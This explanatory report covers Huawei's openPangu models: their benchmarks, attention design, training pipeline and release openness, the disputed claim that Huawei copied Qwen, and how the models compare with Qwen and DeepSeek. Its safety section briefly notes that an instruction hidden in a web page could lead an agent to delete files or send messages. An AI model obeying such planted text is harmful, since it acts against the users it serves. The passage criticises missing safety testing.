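| LiveCodeBench | 59.6 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 57.1 |

The LiveCodeBench row is the weakest comparison, because that test's questions change between versions.

The new 7B model scores higher than the old 72B model on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024 but lower on the other two benchmarks. This is less surprising given that both took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. The 7B model has fewer active parameters but was trained on more than twice as much text. A user who cares mainly about exam-style reasoning therefore gets much the same quality from a model that fits on one card.

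Longer reasoning doesn't always raise scores. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, R-72B-2512 scores 86.3 in fast mode and 79.1 in slow mode, and the 7B model shows a similar drop. On a simulated telecoms help desk, one of several tool-use tests, R-72B-2512 improves only from 48.8 in fast mode to 49.4 in slow mode.

### How openPangu 2.0 reads long inputs

Huawei designed the 2.0 models for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools and reading the results. The text grows as the task goes on, and so does the computation needed for attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation.

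According to 智东西, openPangu 2.0 uses two kinds of attention that need less computation than full attention. They are in separate layers, with one sparse layer for every two sliding-window layers. In a sliding-window layer, each token can draw only on a fixed number of the tokens just before it. This is enough for grammar and most links between neighbouring sentences, and the computation per token stays the same however long the text is.

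The sparse layers let the model attend to tokens further back. A small component that needs little compute scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, and full attention then runs only on the highest-scoring ones. In Flash it keeps 2,048, as mrexodia documents. For a token at the end of a 512K input, that is one in every 256 earlier tokens. The risk is that the scorer leaves out a token that matters, which the layer then can't recover.

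Some outside evidence suggests that the design works to some extent. In tests by mrexodia, a 4-bit version of Flash running on an Nvidia DGX Spark desktop produced about 25 output tokens per second for short inputs and 18.5 with 100,000 tokens of context. It also found a planted fact in texts of up to 100,000 tokens, but that is only about a fifth of the advertised length, and finding one fact is easier than combining many.

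The 2.0 models also have speculative decoding built in. Three extra prediction layers draft the next three tokens, and the main model keeps those before the first one it rejects. If each drafted token had, for example, an 80% chance of acceptance once the model had accepted those before it, each run of the main model would produce 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 2.95 tokens on average instead of one. The speedup depends on the machine. On the DGX Spark, where moving weights out of memory takes most of the time, mrexodia found that drafting usually made generation slightly slower.

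In most language models, each layer adds its result to a single running representation of the token. openPangu 2.0 instead has four such representations and mixes them under a mathematical constraint that keeps training stable. Huawei says this makes the representations more varied.

### Three stages of text, then four specialists

The 2.0 pre-training corpus of about 34 trillion tokens includes web pages, books, PDF files, code and text in many languages. 智东西 describes three stages:

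- 25 trillion tokens of general text, for broad knowledge and language;
- 8 trillion tokens aimed at reasoning, logic and advanced programming;
- 1.4 trillion tokens in a final "annealing" stage, for which Huawei deliberately kept long documents and records of complicated agent tasks.

The last stage is only about 4% of the total, but it comes just before fine-tuning, and long agent records are the material closest to what Huawei wants the model to do. By the same rule of thumb as before, training Pro took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as Pangu Pro MoE. Open Source For You names the chip as the Ascend 910B, but 智东西 describes tuning the training for CloudMatrix 384, a cluster Huawei builds from the newer 910C, so it is unclear which chip was used for most of the training.

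After pre-training, Huawei fine-tuned the model on examples of fast and slow answers. It then made four copies and trained each with reinforcement learning in a different field: logical reasoning, general questions, agent tasks or programming. Each copy had its own data and reward. (These specialists are complete models, unlike the experts inside an MoE layer.) Training them separately avoids the risk that a gain in one field undoes a gain in another, but it leaves the developer with four models instead of the single model it wants.

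Huawei merged them by on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from answers that a teacher has written, as Huawei's first 7B model did. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher only supplies its probability for each token the student chose. Training usually minimises the average over the student's own answers of

Σₜ [log p_student(yₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ)],

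where yₜ is the t-th token and both probabilities depend on the tokens before it. A token that the student found likely and the teacher unlikely adds a lot to the sum, so training makes the student less likely to choose it again. For a programming task the teacher would be the programming specialist. The advantage is that the student gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which a teacher's polished answers would seldom contain.

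### What the results show, and the shortage of chips

According to 智东西, Huawei's technical report for 2.0 compares Pro only with Flash, not with other companies' models. Pro is far ahead on world knowledge and factual reliability, as expected given that it has more than five times as many parameters. Huawei acknowledges a clear gap to the best models from other companies on complex, real-world software engineering. This gap is significant because the model is built for agents, and programming is one of their main uses.

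With 128K tokens of context on Ascend hardware, Flash generated 1,846 tokens per second per card at 15 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second for each user. Pro generated 1,326 per card at 20 milliseconds per token, or about 50 per second for each user. In 2025, Pangu Pro MoE generated 1,148 per card, with much shorter inputs and only about ten tokens per second for each user. Some of the improvement may come from newer hardware. IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026) reports that Huawei also claimed at the launch up to twice the throughput per card of other mainstream open models, but it doesn't name those models.

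Pro is smaller than the 718B model that Huawei had released the year before. At the June conference, Yu said this was because much of Huawei's computing power was going to other Chinese companies, "leaving very limited resources for ourselves", as quoted in China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026). He added that very large models cost a great deal and that Huawei was aiming for efficiency. His account is consistent with the computation required, since training a model with the 718B model's 39 billion active parameters on the same text would have taken more than twice as much as training Pro. Huawei also sells chips, however, and may benefit from saying publicly that its customers are taking most of the supply.

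Yu had his own reasons to discuss Pangu's difficulties, because Huawei had put him back in charge of its language models shortly before 1 October 2025, after reorganising the Pangu team. DIGITIMES reports that many in the market took the reorganisation as a sign that senior executives were dissatisfied, and that Yu called the models' underperformance unacceptable given their early start. The 2.0 models are the first full generation under him.

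### What Huawei promised and what it still withholds

At Huawei Connect in September 2025, Xu Zhijun presented a roadmap for opening the company's AI software by the end of that year, and said Huawei would also fully open its openPangu models. Huawei released the 718B model in October and the 2512 pair probably in December, but without training code. When Yu announced 2.0 in June 2026, IT之家 listed the pre-training code, post-training code and training operators as new additions to what Huawei would open. Huawei therefore kept its 2025 promise only if "fully" meant the weights and the code to run them.

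Huawei did better with 2.0. Yu promised to release seven components, starting on 30 June 2026. Flash came out that day with its operators, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. Huawei had promised Pro for July and released it on 31 July with the technical report, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026). The training code followed on 28 September. Neither the announcement nor the later notices list all seven components. The weights, inference code, technical report, inference operators, training operators, pre-training code and post-training code would make seven, and Huawei has released all of them.

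The training code comes in two packages, openPangu-2.0-Training and openPangu-2.0-RL, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Developers can use the first to train a model from scratch, continue training from Huawei's weights or fine-tune on their own data. The second, according to 李, runs answer generation, scoring and model updates together on an Ascend cluster. It covers mathematics problems with a single answer and programming tasks that take several rounds. It supports GRPO, the method Huawei used for its first 7B model, and GSPO, a variant that measures how far the model has shifted over a whole answer instead of token by token.

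Yu called 2.0 the first model to be opened with its pre-training code, post-training code and operators. He was wrong about the training code, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its OLMo models with their training code and data in 2024. Huawei hasn't published its training data, and its 2.0 notices don't list the four specialist models or the tasks and rewards used to train them. An outside team can therefore use Huawei's methods on its own text, but it can't reproduce openPangu 2.0 or check what data the model was trained on.

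The newest model, openPangu-2.1-Pro, is less open so far. Huawei Cloud began offering it on 15 November 2026, with improvements for agents, programming and inference, according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026). Several of the listed uses involve Huawei's own products, such as operating its HarmonyOS system for phones and other devices, writing apps for that system and generating operators for Ascend chips. The notice calls the model open-source, but neither it nor EconoTimes' *Huawei Cloud Adds openPangu-2.1-Pro to Its MaaS Platform* (2026) mentions a download. Huawei may publish the weights later, as it did with Flash 18 days after announcing it.

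On 30 November Huawei Cloud shut down its hosted versions of 2.0-Flash and 2.0-Pro, as IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026) reports. 每日经济新闻's *华为云即将于本月中旬更新上线盘古模型开源版本* (2026) says some earlier coverage misread the planned withdrawal as Huawei Cloud ending all Pangu sales. Customers of the hosted service had to move to another model four months after Pro's release, while anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

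### Safety testing

Huawei discloses very little safety testing for these models. The card for R-72B-2512 lists 22 benchmarks on knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use, but none on whether the model refuses dangerous requests, resists attempts to bypass its restrictions or behaves safely when it controls software. The card for R-7B-2512 also lacks benchmarks in these three safety areas.

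The nearest thing on either card is a hallucination score, for which an automatic judge estimates how often a model's summaries stick to the source document. R-72B-2512 scores 97.1 out of 100 in slow mode and the 7B model 96.4. The score is useful to anyone planning to summarise reports with a model, but it doesn't measure whether the model would help someone write malware.

智东西's account of the 2.0 technical report covers tests of factual reliability but mentions no safety evaluation. The omission matters more for this generation because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could lead an agent to delete files or send messages. Huawei may well run safety tests internally, but a company that wants to deploy the downloaded weights has no published results to rely on and would have to do the testing itself.

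## How do the releases compare with Qwen and DeepSeek?

Huawei released its open-weight Pangu models in June 2025, later than DeepSeek and Alibaba released theirs. DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January. Alibaba had followed in April with Qwen3, a family of eight models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models, with up to 424 billion parameters, on the same day as Pangu. All three developers used standard licences, so users already had many free Chinese models to choose from.

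Pangu Pro MoE was a mid-sized model compared with the Qwen and DeepSeek releases. In Huawei's own tests, it performed about as well as Qwen3-32B, a strong model but not Alibaba's best. Pangu stood out because Huawei had trained it on Ascend chips, but within a week an anonymous group was disputing how much of that training Huawei had done itself.

### The claim that Huawei copied Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning that it had copied a trained dense model into a larger MoE model and then trained it further. Using the weights Huawei had published on GitCode, the group calculated the standard deviation (the spread of the numbers) of four attention matrices in each layer. They plotted each as a curve across the layers,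 rescaled the four curves and compared them with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, where 1 would mean curves of identical shape. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method needs only a model's weights, which outsiders would not have had if Huawei had kept the model closed.

The post also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue reports. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's program code, which the Apache licence allows if the notice stays in place. It is not evidence of where the weights came from. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was not the result of "incremental training" on another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters. The lab called the use of open-source code "common practice"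 and said it had kept to the licence terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025).

A correlation this high is suspicious enough to need an explanation, but it doesn't prove copying. The method recognised known relatives, including an MoE model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own dense models. But it reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to a single one, and it doesn't give the probability that two unrelated models would match this closely. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) warns that existing methods can mistake models trained on similar data for relatives, and lists Pangu Pro MoE among models of "unclear origin". A stronger test would also compare the individual weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence for this reason, and notes that no neutral party was able to rerun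 HonestAGI's numbers during the dispute. The allegation remains unproven.

### Newer rivals and shared designs

Since 2025, Alibaba has released Qwen3.5, DeepSeek its V4 generation, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, Kimi K3. Huawei's largest 2.0 model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, has 505 billion parameters, about half as many as Kimi K2, which Moonshot released a year earlier. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Zheng Yu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up about 300 gigabytes in a mostly 8-bit version. That implies roughly 300 billion parameters, around three times as many as openPangu-2.0-Flash.

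Huawei's newer models also look a lot more like DeepSeek's than Pangu Pro MoE did. 智东西 lists the main components of 2.0-Pro, and rivals had published several of them first:

- The sparse attention is DeepSeek's design.
- Multi-head latent attention, also from DeepSeek, shrinks the KV cache by storing keys and values in compressed form. mrexodia puts Flash's cache at only about 12 gigabytes for a full 512K-token input.
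- The four parallel representations of each token follow a method that DeepSeek published around the start of 2026.
- Huawei trained the model with Muon, a rule for updating the weights that Moonshot had already used on large models.

Using published methods is normal and is different from copying someone's weights. But it means Huawei's model design now offers less that users couldn't get elsewhere than it did in 2025, when Huawei had its own router. The most distinctive thing about 2.0 is how it runs on Ascend.

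None of this shows which models are better, and Huawei's report on 2.0 gives no scores for rivals. A fair ranking would need one tester to run all the models on the same questions with the same settings.

### A speech model that swaps Qwen for Pangu

Speech researchers have made one such outside comparison, though with the older 7B model. A group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an had already built OSUM, a speech-understanding system that uses Alibaba's Qwen2 as its language model. In *OSUM-Pangu*, Liao, Geng and colleagues (2026) replaced Qwen2 with openPangu-Embedded-7B-V1.1 and trained the new system on Ascend 910B chips.

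The system uses an encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to turn a recording into a series of vectors. A small adapter network then shortens the series to a quarter of its length and converts it into a form that the language model can process alongside the user's written instruction. Liao and colleagues trained the system in three stages. In the first, it learned speech tasks from fixed labels. In the second, it learned to work out which task a user wanted from ordinary sentences. The third stage combined the two.

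| Test | OSUM (with Qwen2) | OSUM-Pangu | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin transcription, WenetSpeech, two test sets (% errors) | 6.46 / 5.34 | 7.40 / 10.49 | 8.84 / 8.40 |
| English transcription, LibriSpeech, two test sets (% errors) | 2.19 / 5.53 | 3.51 / 8.36 | 1.6 / 3.6 |
| Recognising vocal sounds (% correct) | 82.58 | 73.04 | 93.3 |
| Recognising emotion, MELD (% correct) | 53.38 | 36.40 | 55.3 |
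| Recognising emotion, MER2023 (% correct) | 86.43 | 89.19 | not given |
| Speaker's gender (% correct) | 99.41 | 97.48 | 97.25 |
| Speaker's age group (% correct) | 76.52 | 83.31 | 35.53 |

Liao and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of mainstream GPU-based models, which is generous. The Qwen2 version beat the Pangu version on ten of twelve measures, counting three further transcription scores, even though Qwen2 is the older language model. The Pangu version did better on age and on one of the two emotion tests.

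Part of the gap may arise because OSUM-Pangu accepts free-form requests, which is harder than working from the fixed prompts OSUM needs. But when the team gave OSUM-Pangu fixed prompts, its transcription accuracy hardly changed, and its score on vocal sounds rose only to 77.74. Differences in training could also matter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. OSUM-Pangu was clearly better than the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio at working out what a user wanted. It carried out the intended task 90.2% of the time, against 71.3% for Qwen2-Audio, with a DeepSeek model as the judge.

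For Huawei, the more useful result is probably that a university group could train and run the whole system on Ascend.

### How many people use openPangu?

李 reports that by 28 September 2026, GitCode showed 22,068 downloads of 2.0-Flash and 8,834 of 2.0-Pro. Flash had been available for 90 days and Pro for 59, so they averaged about 245 and 150 downloads a day. Pro's figure is respectable for a model whose 16-bit weights take up about a terabyte.

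The download counts for Qwen and DeepSeek are much higher. Downloads of the whole Qwen family on Hugging Face passed 700 million by January 2026. DeepSeek-R1 and its variants passed 10 million there in February 2025, within weeks of release. These counts aren't comparable with GitCode's. The Qwen total covers hundreds of models over several years, and both totals include other people's versions. Hugging Face also has a much larger international audience, and automated systems that repeatedly download the same files can inflate a count. Huawei also publishes 2.0-Pro on Hugging Face, so the GitCode figure leaves out some of its downloads.

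A fair comparison would count downloads of a Qwen model and a Pangu model of similar size, on the same site, over the same number of days after release. But the gap in downloads is so large that openPangu almost certainly has far fewer users. Downloads are still a poor guide to how many people use a model, because a company can download the weights once and serve thousands of customers.

Outside developers have done some substantial work with the models. The standard version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, couldn't load Flash's unusual design, so the developer mrexodia wrote a version that could, for Nvidia's DGX Spark and Apple computers. A 3-bit version of the weights takes up 42 gigabytes and fits on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory. It predicts text slightly less well than the 4-bit version, with a perplexity of 3.70 against 3.46 (lower is better).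 There were only 45 downloads in the month up to early July 2026, but Flash had then been out for only a few days.

*Accelerating OpenPangu Inference on NPU via Speculative Decoding* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, University of Science and Technology of China, 2026) describes a way to run the 7B model up to 1.35 times as fast on Ascend. The team used Medusa, a form of speculative decoding that adds small prediction heads to the model, each of which guesses a token further ahead. Medusa usually builds a new tree of possible continuations at every step, but Ascend chips run fastest when the software has fixed the shape of every calculation in advance, so the team worked out one tree beforehand and reused it.

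The speedup equals the number of tokens accepted per step divided by the relative time per step. For outputs of 128 tokens, the speedup was 1.78 / 1.32 ≈ 1.35. At 1,024 tokens it was 1.65 / 1.77 ≈ 0.93, so the accelerated model was slower than the ordinary one. As it stands, the method is of little use for the long answers of Pangu's slow mode.

### What it takes to run a rival's model on Ascend

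Zheng Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips for two demanding jobs. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded twenty other models' answers to questions about values and safety. The other used a version of the same model that could also read images. Both ran on vLLM-Ascend, a Huawei-maintained version of the open-source serving program vLLM for Ascend chips.

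Both jobs required changes to the software, and Zheng Yu ended up with twelve patches. Some of the faults caused crashes, which are easy to notice. In a more dangerous one, the software merged parallel representations that should have stayed separate when it passed work from one group of chips to the next, and the model kept running but produced wrong output. Several faults appeared only with real requests, after the software had seemed to start normally.

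Even after the patches, the chips sometimes reported memory errors that stopped the service. Zheng Yu added a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Some features meant to increase speed also had to be dropped, and the safest set-up did not use speculative decoding. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at once. With six, requests piled up and total throughput fell.

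For comparison, Huawei reported serving 456 simultaneous requests with Pangu Pro MoE on four accelerators. The models and workloads were different, and a "stream" may not equal one request, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how much Huawei's tuning helps. They do suggest that a buyer shouldn't expect another developer's model running on Ascend to match the figures Huawei published for its own.

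Both jobs worked in the end, and the image-reading model matched or exceeded its reference scores. Zheng Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that the main burden is engineering time. The study covers a single server and one release line of the software, and later versions may have fixed some of these faults. It also has no matching test on Nvidia chips, so it can't show how much more work Ascend takes.

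### Is Huawei competing with these models or trying to host them?

Huawei may want developers to choose Pangu over Qwen and DeepSeek, and some of its behaviour fits this. It compared Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen3-32B in 2025, and at the 2.0 launch it advertised up to twice the throughput per card of other open models. Yu Chengdong has said he wants Pangu to be the best model in the world. Huawei also publishes openPangu on Hugging Face, where international users download Qwen.

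On the other reading, openPangu is mainly meant to show what Ascend chips can do, and Huawei is happy for customers to run other developers' models on them. According to 凤凰网科技, Huawei was still describing openPangu as a best-practice reference for Ascend in July 2026. Under Wang Tao's strategy of that September, other developers train their models on Huawei's hardware.

Huawei has also worked to support its supposed rivals. It announced Ascend support for Qwen3 when Alibaba released the models in April 2025, and for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp that September. By July 2026 vLLM-Ascend had a file written specifically for DeepSeek V4. Yu Chengdong explained the modest size of 2.0-Pro by saying that much of Huawei's computing power was going to other Chinese companies. If Huawei's main aim had been to beat Qwen and DeepSeek, it would probably have kept more of that power for Pangu.

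The second reading fits the open releases better, since Huawei makes its money from hardware whichever model a customer runs. Alibaba is more of a competitor because it also designs AI chips and rents out computing power, but the two companies compete more for cloud customers than for downloads of free models. Pangu's quality does matter, however, when Huawei uses it in its own products.

The shared designs could make openPangu a more useful demonstration of Ascend. Zheng Yu found that Ascend's support was least mature for the parts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that handle MoE routing, sparse attention, parallel representations and multi-token prediction. openPangu 2.0 uses all four, so Huawei has had to make them work well on its chips. Huawei reports a 30% gain in training efficiency from tuning for Ascend. A customer who runs DeepSeek through vLLM-Ascend will benefit only if that software gets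 the improvements too.
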